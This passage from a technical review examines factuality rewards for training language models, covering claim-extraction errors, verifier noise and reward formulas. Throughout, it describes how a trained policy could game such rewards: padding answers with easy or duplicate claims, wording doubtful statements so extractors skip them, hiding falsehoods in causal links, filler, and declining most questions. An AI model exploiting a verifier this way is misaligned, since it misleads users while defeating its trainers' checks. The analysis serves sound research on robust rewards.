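| Lost relation | The library and the school, but not the link between them | The sentence earns two out of two |

Real extractors make similar mistakes. Song and colleagues found that FActScore's method extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography without naming the person. SAFE split a statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so a response can get credit four times for one fact.

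There is no natural place to stop splitting a response into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example that California and New York banned plastic bags. An extractor could split this into one claim per state, then keep splitting until it reached "California exists". Some sentences also lose their point when split at all, such as Song and colleagues' example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements.

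### When missing context matters

A claim taken out of a paragraph always loses some context, and people often disagree about how much it needs. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest counting missing context as an error only if restoring it would change the verdict. In their example, a sentence says that John Smith defended government regulation in a podcast episode about electric vehicles, and the extractor lists "John Smith supports government regulations". If a search found Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, the verifier would reject this claim, even though it seems clear and its source sentence was true. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped secure Bush's presidency doesn't name the court, but this isn't an error because only one court fits.

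Their test has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible.
2. The verifier searches separately for evidence on the original claim and on the fuller one.
3. The researchers compare the two verdicts, and the original claim fails if they differ.

The test also checks whether evidence for the short claim supports the full one, because a claim can get the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" might come from a sentence about Stephen Miller, whom people have called the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search could confirm the claim with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. The reward would be correct, but the same search would also confirm the claim if the sentence about Stephen Miller were false.

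### How often splitting goes wrong

Estimates of the error rate vary with what researchers count as an error. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a verifier for answers to veterinary questions, reports one of the lower rates. It examined how the verifier had split 120 randomly chosen segments of text and found faults in 11 of them. Five changed the meaning slightly, three left a segment partly unsplit, two contained an unresolved pronoun or similar reference, and one was uninformative. There was no omitted or invented content. Correcting the faults changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

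Metropolitansky and Larson report that 99% of the claims from Claimify, their own extractor, followed from the source sentence. A language model made this judgement, and it disagreed with the researchers' labels on 5 of 80 test claims, so the true share could differ by a few points. The figure also doesn't measure omissions, because only extracted claims were checked against the source.

The results for VeriScore were less favourable in the audit by Amatya and colleagues. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 extracted items (8%) were not claims. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, for example, VeriScore extracted bare song titles such as "One Moment More" and marked them as supported. The 8% rate may not hold for ordinary output, because the researchers balanced the sample by verdict and relevance.

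People and programs also split text differently. When Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's splitting with manual splitting, the number of claims differed for 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators for 48 of these and fewer for 18. Both versions may be reasonable, but the choice affects how much weight a sentence gets in the reward.

The same program can also extract different claims from the same response. In the two VeriScore runs, the claim lists matched for fewer than half of the responses. Many of the differences may be harmless changes of wording, but a change in the number of claims can alter the reward even when every verdict is correct. A response with nine true claims and three false ones scores 0.75. If the extractor splits one of the false claims in two, the score falls to 0.69. If this happens to only one answer in a group of four equally accurate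 answers, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58.

Amatya and colleagues also scored one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts, and the two average scores differed by 1.5 points out of 100. Changes in splitting, searches and verdicts could all have contributed to this difference, and with so few prompts its uncertainty ranged from −2 to +5 points.

Omissions are harder to measure, because most audits begin with the extractor's own list. Qian and colleagues point out this problem in their audit of the legal citation checker. Their annotators labelled the assertions the checker had extracted, so they could not notice any that it had dropped or split too far. Accounting for splitting errors could therefore only lower the checker's 88% detection rate. If the checker had dropped one in ten of the poorly supported assertions before checking them, the real detection rate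 would be 79%. To find omissions, annotators have to read the response and write their own list first, which takes much longer than labelling an existing list.

### True parts and a false whole

The error in the last row of the first table has the most serious consequences, because every claim on the list is true and every verdict is correct. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that language models produce misleading text of this kind without being asked to mislead. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. For each name, they gave a model five retrieved passages, which could be about different people, and asked it for a biography.

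Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined facts about two men with that name. It gave the birth year of a swimmer and the death year of a man known for American football. A reader would think that one man was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Each fact is supported by one of Wikipedia's two Dick Hanley pages, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%.

Chiang and Lee's alternative to FActScore, D-FActScore, groups facts that a reader would think describe the same person. It then links each group to one Wikipedia page and checks the group's facts against only that page. Human annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models, and Chiang and Lee also ran automatic versions of both.

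| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | Gap, human | Gap, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 7.3 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which kept the individual facts accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people who share a name. A reward based on FActScore would therefore have favoured the model that misled readers more. The gaps between the two scores are probably much larger than in ordinary biographies, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous names. The automatic version of D-FActScore found only about half of the human-measured gap for Llama, so using it as a reward would catch only part of the problem.

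Grouping facts by person doesn't help detect a false link between two facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that says Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first, and their method doesn't check the "because".

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark for one kind of false link, events told in the wrong order. It starts with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, the researchers shuffled them, and the model wrote a new version in which the events happened in the shuffled order. People checked 200 of these false versions and found that nearly all changed the meaning while leaving the individual events intact.

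The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance, in percent, that an evaluator scores a random true summary above a random false one. Guessing would give 50. At the hardest level, only 5–15% of event pairs were in the wrong order.

| Evaluator | Average of four levels | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.45 | 49.65 |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.63 | 56.30 |
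| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole text | 63.49 | 59.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 64.23 | 58.57 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 65.25 | 57.87 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, while the same language model reading the whole text did noticeably better. DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptions, checks each claim, and then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source:

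DoveScore = w × E × O + (1 − w) × D

Here w is the share of claims that are events, E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and O is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose a biography has six events and four descriptions, all supported by the source, but places 3 of the 15 pairs of events in the wrong order. Then O is 0.8 and the score is 0.88, whereas FActScore would give 1.

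DoveScore was only one point better on average than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, and slightly worse at the hardest level. It checks the order of events but not other links between them, such as cause. The texts are retellings of fiction, and the evaluators had the full source document, which a web verifier wouldn't have. Events in the wrong order may therefore be even harder to detect in factuality training.

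Joining true claims can also add new false ones. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes splitting text into claims and using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to merge them into new training text. If both steps had been faithful, the result would have been 100% factual, but the paper reports 94.4% for text from one model and 92.7% for text from another. In a sample of 20 texts with errors, merging had introduced the error in 5. A claim checker can catch these errors because they appear as new claims, unlike a false "because" that is left out of the list of claims.

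### How a policy could benefit

If the extractor counts paraphrases as separate claims, a reward equal to the share of supported claims can favour repetition over removing a falsehood. For example, an answer with six true claims and four false ones scores 0.60. Deleting one false claim raises the score to 0.67, while adding two paraphrases of each of two true claims raises it to 0.71.

| Strategy | Example | Evidence |
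|---|---|---|
| Repeating easy facts | Calling Ilves an architect, a designer of buildings and a member of the architectural profession | The extractor has counted duplicates in trained models' answers, but training may not have caused them |
| Avoiding extraction | "Many would call the school the fruit of her prize" | Predicted |
| Hedging | "She may have designed the school in 1998" | Predicted |
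| Moving the falsehood into a link | "Because her library won a prize, she got the job" | Chat models make such errors, but that training increases them is only predicted |

Amatya and colleagues found duplicate claims when VeriScore was applied to a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers written by a model trained with FactAlign. VeriScore gave separate credit for "was a community leader" and "was an community leader". The grammatical error suggests that the extractor created the second version, perhaps from a phrase like "an activist and community leader". A policy might get credit for duplicate claims without repeating itself if it could learn which phrases the extractor tends to list twice.

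Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward also gives a small incentive to make more claims. It divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so a response with five claims, all supported, earns 0.83, and one with ten earns 0.91. But in Amatya and colleagues' shortened version of that training, the number of claims per biography fell from 27.6 to 25.4, so there is no sign that the model learned to inflate its claim count.

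Retraining a small model with FactAlign shortened its answers from 705 to 593 words but raised the number of claims per 100 words from 7.7 to 10.0. The share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%, so the model did not add claims by repeating whole sentences. Its unsupported claims grew faster than its supported ones. FactAlign learns from answers labelled good or bad, not from a policy gradient, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

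A policy could also avoid penalties by writing doubtful statements in a form that the extractor skips. If it reworded one of the four false claims above as an opinion, its reward would rise to 0.67, the same as if it had deleted the claim. Song and colleagues found that VeriScore extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from stories, compared with 2.08 from biographies. Extracting so few claims is correct for real fiction, but the difference shows how strongly the kind of text affects what gets checked.

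The number of extracted claims can fall because the policy makes fewer claims or because the extractor misses more of them. Chen, Asai and colleagues' policy cut its extracted claims per biography by more than half, but some of the uncertain statements it seemed to have removed could have survived in wording that the extractor ignored. Researchers could check by having people list the factual statements in answers from before and after training, and measuring what share the extractor found.

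A bug that affected Amatya and colleagues' reproduction of KnowRL shows that formatting alone can hide a large share of a response from the claim extractor. KnowRL is a method that includes a factuality reward for the model's written reasoning. Its released code dropped the tag that marks the start of the reasoning before passing the text to the extractor. The number of extracted facts fell from 11.8 to 5.3 per response, and two fifths of the responses had none. A policy that controlled a similar marker could learn to produce the same effect.

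How much a policy gains from avoiding extraction depends partly on how the reward scores an answer from which no claims are extracted. VeriScore usually gives such an answer a precision of zero. On fact-seeking instructions, the model trained with FAITH, which often answered in a word or two, had a precision of 0.101 under this rule and 0.781 when Amatya and colleagues excluded those answers. Scoring such answers zero discourages a policy from hiding all its claims from the extractor, but the policy could still leave one easy claim visible and hide the rest.

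Hedging complicates extraction because admitting uncertainty is often appropriate. If the extractor turns "she may have designed the school in 1998" into "she designed the school in 1998", the policy loses credit for a wrong date that it gave only as a possibility. If the extractor skips the sentence, the policy can include any guess without penalty by adding "may". If it keeps the "may", the verifier needs a rule for what evidence supports a possibility. The reward might therefore encourage or discourage hedging depending on a detail of the extraction prompt.

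Training could exploit false links because models already produce them. In Chiang and Lee's human evaluation, Llama's biographies appeared to describe 1.0 people on average but contained facts from the lives of 1.7. Suppose one answer in a GRPO group gives only the few facts known about the swimmer, and another adds true facts about the other Dick Hanley. Every claim in both answers would count as supported, so a reward that also favors detail would be higher for the second. Training would then reinforce mixing up the two men.

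### Removing duplicates

Deleting identical claims does little to reduce repetition because few duplicates are identical. Metropolitansky and Larson removed the repeats within each sentence from four extractors' output, which eliminated 452 of 73,681 claims, or 0.6%. The same step would not have removed either the duplicate version of "community leader" or the overlap among the four claims about Longwood House.

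A stronger rule would delete any claim that another claim on the list already implies. Longwood House would then earn credit once, for being one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. But a biography with 28 claims has 378 pairs to compare, and a model that wrongly labels one claim as implied by another would delete a separate fact. Keeping only the most specific claim also rules out partial credit. If the search confirmed that Longwood House is a Napoleonic museum but not that it is among the world's best, the policy would earn no credit for either.

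Another option is to improve the extractor. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) scores each set of claims for uniqueness and coverage, meaning how much of the original sentence the claims capture. Coverage matters because an extractor scored only on uniqueness could avoid duplicates by leaving information out.

### Keeping context in claims

Extractors can prevent many pronoun and qualifier errors by reading the surrounding sentences, as VeriScore does. Claimify also puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show an auditor which words the extractor added. Added words are more likely to be wrong than words taken from the sentence.

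However, Song and colleagues found that Google searches for long, complex claims can fail to return relevant pages, which would raise β. Metropolitansky and Larson's test allows for this. If only the shorter claim retrieves evidence good enough to support the fuller version, the test counts that in the shorter claim's favour.

When the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify also skips the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This prevents invented claims and makes sense for checking finished text, but in training it would allow a policy to hide a false statement by putting it in an ambiguous sentence. Counting skipped sentences as unsupported would prevent this but would also penalise harmless ambiguity.

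### Checking whole sentences

A verifier could avoid splitting errors by checking each sentence whole. This would be cheaper, and several studies suggest that it might not reduce accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into atomic facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while costing two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that breaking numerical claims into yes/no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and misled the model.

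Splitting a claim into parts seems to help when each part gets its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score on one dataset by 0.06 when the evidence matched the individual parts. When every part received the same evidence as the original claim, F1 barely changed on that dataset and fell by 0.07 on another. VeriScore searches separately for each claim, so it is closer to the first case, although its searches may not find matching evidence.

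The main risk of checking whole sentences is that the verifier may miss a false part because the other parts are true. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a verdict model can accept a three-part claim when the evidence strongly supports two parts and contradicts the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found similar errors, in which the verifier accepted unsplit claims on partial evidence. A policy could exploit this by surrounding a false detail with true ones in a long sentence. A strict verifier would create the opposite problem, because the policy would lose all credit for a sentence with a single wrong date.

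The best amount of splitting probably depends on the text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed rules may work poorly when some sentences contain many more facts than others. A verifier could also check the facts separately and then check each link between them, such as "because", "after" or "therefore", as its own claim. DoveScore does this for the order of events, but Zheng and colleagues tested it only as an evaluator, so their results don't show how a policy would respond to DoveScore as a reward.

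## How claim verdicts are combined into one reward

After the verifier judges every claim, a formula combines the verdicts into a single reward. Depending on the formula, one wrong verdict can lower the reward by a few hundredths of a point or eliminate it entirely. Some formulas also reward poor answers even when every verdict is right.

### Measured precision and its variance

Suppose a response has T claims and the verifier marks S of them as supported. The simplest reward is the measured precision, S/T. If a share p of the claims is true, the verifier accepts true claims at a rate of 1 − β and false ones at a rate of α, so the expected reward is:

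E[S/T] = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + Jp

J is Youden's J, which equals 1 − α − β. If two responses face the same error rates, the expected gap between their rewards is J times the gap in their true precision. For example, if α is 0.05 and β is 0.20, J is 0.75, so responses with true precisions of 0.60 and 0.70 receive average rewards of 0.50 and 0.575.

Individual scores vary around these averages. If errors on different claims are independent, the variance is:

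Var(S/T) = [pβ(1 − β) + (1 − p)α(1 − α)] / T

For responses with 25 claims, the two scores have standard deviations of 0.068 and 0.071, almost as large as the 0.075 gap between their averages. Under a normal approximation, the more accurate response scores higher about 78% of the time.

Errors within a response may not be independent. If the verdicts tend to err in the same direction, with a correlation of ρ between any two of the T claims, the variance is roughly 1 + (T − 1)ρ times what it would be if errors were independent. For 25 claims and a ρ of 0.5, that is 13 times. The more accurate response then gets the higher reward only about 58% of the time.

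| Correlation between errors | 25 claims per response | 100 claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 59% |

Longer responses give a much more reliable ranking if errors are independent, but barely help if errors are correlated. (The normal approximation is crude at a correlation of 0.5, so the bottom row is only a rough guide.)

Nobody has measured ρ in factuality training. Verifier errors do harm when they affect one response's reward more than the others'. This could happen if one biography of Marta Ilves concentrates on her early career, which only local newspapers covered, while another describes her famous buildings. Errors that lowered every biography's reward equally would do no harm.

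The error rates estimated earlier from the VeriScore audit for biographies (α = 0.03, β = 0.32) give J = 0.65. If each biography has 28 claims and the errors are independent, the response with a true precision of 0.70 would score higher than the one with 0.60 about 73% of the time.

### When another claim raises the score

A policy can also change its score by adding or dropping claims. Suppose it adds a claim that has a probability a of being marked supported. The expected ratio becomes (S + a)/(T + 1), which is higher than S/T only if:

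a > S/T

An extra claim raises a response's expected score if the claim's chance of a "supported" verdict is higher than the response's current score. Whether the claim is true affects the score only by changing that chance.

For example, a biography of Ilves with 15 of 25 claims supported scores 0.60. The policy could add that she designed a village boathouse, which is true but appears only in an old local newspaper. It could instead add that her memoir came out in 2011, which is false but appears on several websites. If the verifier has a 40% chance of accepting the boathouse claim and a 70% chance of accepting the false date, then on average adding the boathouse claim lowers the score to 0.592 and adding the false date raises it to 0.604.

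The threshold also rises as the policy improves. With a β of 0.20, the verifier has an 80% chance of accepting an average true claim. Once a response scores above 0.80, adding such a claim lowers its expected score, even if the policy assigns the claim a 100% probability of being true. Only claims that are easier than average to verify can still raise the expected score.

### Adding a target for detail

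One way to discourage very short answers is to combine precision with a measure of recall. F1@K does this by setting a target of K supported claims. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Below the target, this simplifies to:

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

Under F1@K, adding a claim raises the expected score if a, its chance of being accepted, is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current F1@K. With 15 of 25 claims supported and a K of 20, the threshold falls from 0.60 (S/T) to 0.33. Adding the boathouse claim now raises the expected score, but so would adding a false claim with a 35% chance of being accepted. Once the response has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and the threshold returns to roughly S/T.

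K therefore determines how much guessing the reward encourages. FactAlign used a K of 100 to sort responses into good and bad examples. When Amatya and colleagues scored the model FactAlign started from, its responses averaged 46 claims, about 31 of them supported. Adding a claim to such a response raises its expected F1@100 if the claim has more than a 21% chance of being accepted. K is also hard to set objectively. VeriScore uses the median number of claims in a set of responses, which changes with the models in the set. Amatya and colleagues found that raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1 on the same biographies from 0.442 to 0.331.

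The table compares how the two extra claims affect four rewards. The last two give the whole response either 1 or 0.

| Reward | Adding the boathouse (true, 40% chance of acceptance) | Adding the wrong date (false, 70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| S/T | 0.600 → 0.592 | 0.600 → 0.604 |
| F1@20 | 0.667 → 0.670 | 0.667 → 0.683 |
| 1 if every claim is supported | Chance of passing falls by 60% | Chance of passing falls by 30% |
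| 1 if no claim is contradicted | Almost no change, because few pages mention it | Little change if most pages repeat the error |

The first three rewards are higher for the false claim than for the true one, and the fourth is nearly the same for both. Changing the formula can't give the true claim the higher reward as long as the verifier is more likely to accept the false one.

### All-or-nothing rewards

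*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that starts at 1 if the reference material supports every claim and 0 otherwise, then subtracts penalties for bad formatting and for the density of information. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses a similar baseline reward, which is 1 only if no sentence is unsupported or contradictory.

False refutes add up quickly under such a rule. If β is 0.1 and errors are independent, a response with twenty true claims passes 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and one with five true claims passes 59% of the time. An extra claim can never raise the chance of passing, so the reward favours short answers even more strongly than S/T does.

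However, few false responses pass. If α is 0.05, a response with nineteen true claims and one false one passes only 0.7% of the time. For whole responses, the verifier in this example has a β of 0.88 and an α of 0.007, even though its β for individual claims is only 0.1. Researchers who want to apply results from mathematics need these response-level rates.

Correlated errors have the opposite effect here from their effect on S/T. If all twenty verdicts were right or wrong together, the completely true response would pass 90% of the time instead of 12%.

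Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many systems reduce rewards to 0 or 1 to make the verifier harder to exploit, but that the verifier can still accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. They studied tasks with checkable answers rather than factuality, but the point applies to any verifier.

### Failing a response only for contradictions

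A contradiction-only reward avoids most false refutes caused by missing evidence. The counts from Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, discussed earlier, suggested that penalising missing evidence separated individual true and false claims better than penalising only contradictions. For whole responses with more than two claims, penalising only contradictions gives better separation.

In that example, evidence was missing for 26% of true claims and 48% of false ones, and the verifier made no mistakes when it had evidence. Consider a response with twenty claims that is either completely true or contains one false claim:

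| Rule for passing | All twenty true | One of twenty false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim is supported | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2 points |
| No claim is contradicted | 100% | 48% | 52 points |

Requiring support for every claim leaves almost nothing to learn from, because nearly every response fails. The contradiction rule passes almost half of the responses with one false claim, but it still distinguishes such responses from completely true ones. The calculation assumes that evidence goes missing independently for each claim, so it probably exaggerates how badly the first rule performs. It also assumes that the verifier never mistakes a true claim for a contradicted one. If that happened for 1% of true claims, the completely true response would pass 82% of the time.

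### Binary RAR against a continuous reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a contradiction reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response against eight passages from the stored web pages for any contradiction, without first extracting claims. For comparison, they trained with a VeriScore reward, in which the same model extracted each claim and checked it against four shorter passages.

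The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. The first three columns show the percentage of claims or answers that were wrong, so lower is better. The last two show results on tests of general answer quality, where higher is better.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Short answers | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
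| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Binary RAR kept answer quality close to its original level, while the VeriScore reward lowered it. The factuality results were less clear-cut. The two rewards were almost tied on WildHallucinations, a test covering a wide range of people, places and things, and differed most on short-answer questions, where Binary RAR gives full reward for "I don't know". After training with Binary RAR, the policy declined to answer 55% of the questions in one of the two short-answer tests, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

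Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that Binary RAR is less sensitive to verifier noise because it gives no partial credit for changes of style, it doesn't depend on a claim extractor, and irrelevant search results don't make one response look better than another. The arguments are plausible, but the researchers did not measure the verifier's α or β, or add known errors to either reward to compare the effects.

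Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, do suggest that no single feature explains the result:

- **A pass mark for VeriScore.** The response earned 1 if at least about half of its claims had support. The reward remained sensitive to style, and answer quality fell.
- **The share of claims without a contradiction.** This is the variant described earlier, which led to less relevant answers.
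- **A rating from 0 to 10.** The verifier still read the whole response, but the policy learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly.

A pass mark in the middle of the range doesn't remove noise either. In the earlier example with 25 claims, the response with a true precision of 0.60 has an average measured precision of 0.50, so wrong verdicts would determine whether it passed.

There is also a theoretical argument for the binary reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues show that it makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. This follows from the way training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If κ is the weight of that penalty, the best policy is:

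π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(y) / κ)

Here π₀ is the starting model and r(y) is the reward for response y. The probability of every response that earns 1 is multiplied by the same factor, so the relative probabilities of these responses don't change and no passing style is favored over another.

With an imperfect verifier, however, this protection applies to the responses that pass, which are not always the error-free ones. If each true claim has a small chance of being wrongly marked as contradicted, long error-free responses have a lower expected reward than short ones. The policy would then shift towards short answers even when longer ones are completely true.

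The penalty also has to be strong enough to stop the policy from earning its reward with short, uninformative answers. This happened in one ablation with κ at 0.001, and raising κ to 0.003 prevented it. The main run with Qwen3-8B also used 0.001 but kept its AlpacaEval score, so the right value may depend on the model or on when training stops.

The comparison with VeriScore is between two complete methods, not just between a binary reward and a continuous one. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps because its general scores were falling, while Binary RAR typically ran for 2,000. The VeriScore reward also seems to have lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use to prevent padding.

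An independent comparison found much less difference between the rewards. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with each reward to serve as baselines for their own method. The table gives the average VeriScore F1, out of 100, on five factuality benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
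| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards were never more than 0.7 points apart, and neither was consistently ahead. The choice of metric explains part of the contrast with the earlier results, because F1 gives credit for detail and the share of wrong claims does not. But it can't easily explain all of it. With a K of 20, the drop in incorrect claims per biography that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for Binary RAR would raise F1 from about 0.35 to 0.51, whereas Luo and colleagues found almost no change for Qwen3-8B on biographies (39.9 to 40.1). It isn't clear which result is more typical, because Luo and colleagues used a different evaluation and researchers sometimes tune baselines less carefully than their own method.

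### Rewards for declining to answer

Under Binary RAR, an answer that makes no claims can't contradict anything, so declining always earns at least as much reward as answering. KnowRL, which rewards factual reasoning, instead gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, plus separate terms for format and factuality. If the verifier has a probability m of marking an answer correct, answering earns 3m − 1 on average, so declining is better whenever m is below two thirds.

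Verifier errors raise the confidence a policy needs before it should answer. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.20, then m is 0.05 + 0.75p, where p is now the chance that the answer is correct, and the policy should answer only if p is above 0.82. Training on these verdicts would therefore teach it to decline, for example, a question it has a 75% chance of answering correctly.

In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction of KnowRL, the policy declined 97–100% of questions by the final fifth of training in four of five runs. In the other run, which used both the published supervised stage and the lower of two learning rates, the policy declined only 0.2%. All five runs had the incentive to decline, so the starting point and the learning rate determined whether the policy learned to decline most questions.

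### Checking only a sample of claims

Checking every claim is expensive, so a system might check a random few and pass the response if they are all supported. This creates an incentive for padding. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate the chance that such a check misses every false claim. If a response has n claims, f of them false, and the verifier checks b, the chance is:

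q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. Suppose the verifier checks five claims and two are false. The last column assumes that, before the check, half of all responses are completely true.

| Claims in the response | Chance that a response with two false claims passes | Chance that a passing response is completely true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
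| 20 | 55% | 64% |
| 40 | 76% | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 53% |

A policy could therefore quadruple its chance of passing by surrounding the same two false claims with seventy true ones. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern with sets of claims from two fact-checking datasets. They assumed the verifier judges each sampled claim correctly, and they did not train a policy.

Verifier errors don't remove the incentive to add true claims. With an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.1, the chance of passing rises from 15% with ten claims to 52% with eighty. If the verifier checked every claim, each extra true claim would add another risk of a false refute, but it checks a sample of only five, so that risk doesn't grow with the length of the response.

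With the ratio S/T, by contrast, checking a random sample of claims gives the same average score as checking every claim, but with more variance. Padding a response with easily verified claims raises S/T whether the verifier checks every claim or only a sample.

The verifier has to check more claims as the number of claims in a response grows, or a pass becomes less informative. In Bańka and Chudziak's example, a passing response with ten claims is at least 80% likely to be completely true if the verifier checks five of them. For a response with eighty claims, the verifier has to check forty to reach the same likelihood.

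Verifiers that read the whole response may have a related problem. Binary RAR retrieves eight passages however many claims a response makes, so a response with more claims gets fewer passages per claim. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models' performance varied with the length of the response and the position of the error in it. However, the policy trained with Binary RAR learned to make fewer claims, and neither observation shows that Binary RAR encourages padding.

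### Adding terms for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a reward to prevent answers that are accurate but too short or off topic:

R = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. In the third, B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead.

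The detail term lowers the threshold for adding a claim. For the biography with 15 of 25 claims supported, the first term alone gives a threshold of 0.58. If λ is 0.1 and the logarithm is natural, the threshold falls to 0.50. The boathouse claim, with a 40% chance of acceptance, is still below it. A general statement such as "architects design buildings" is almost certain to be accepted, so adding it raises both terms.

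Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
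| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. Adding a reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, although it might have been expected to lower precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found more general statements in the answers that were correct but less relevant to the question. VeriScore scored this change as an improvement, while GPT-4o judged it to be worse.

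The relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points compared with precision alone and lowered precision by less than 2 points. The paper's main model uses this version, with no separate reward for detail. The size of the effect is perhaps surprising, since the term adds at most 0.1 to the reward. One possible reason is that answers to the same prompt often have similar precision, so a difference of 0.1 can determine which scores higher.

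All these results rely on automatic evaluation, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that training against VeriScore could fit the policy to VeriScore's quirks. They used different language models for the training reward and the final evaluation to reduce this risk. The win rate measures overall quality, so it can't show how much of each change came from relevance.

### Irrelevant claims in the reproduction

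Amatya and colleagues' shortened reproduction used the precision and relevance terms, with λ set to 0 as in the released code. They call claims that are supported but irrelevant to the prompt "filler". Biographies with more filler received higher rewards on average, and the relevance term did little to prevent this. The judge preferred the new answers about a third of the time, so the term contributed only 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3.

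However, 36% of the biographies contained filler, no more than for the other models that gave long answers. The average reward also barely rose during a first run without the relevance term, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The reproduction therefore shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training made filler more common.

Filler may have been a bigger problem outside biographies. The table shows the share of supported claims that a language model judged irrelevant, calculated from Amatya and colleagues' averages.

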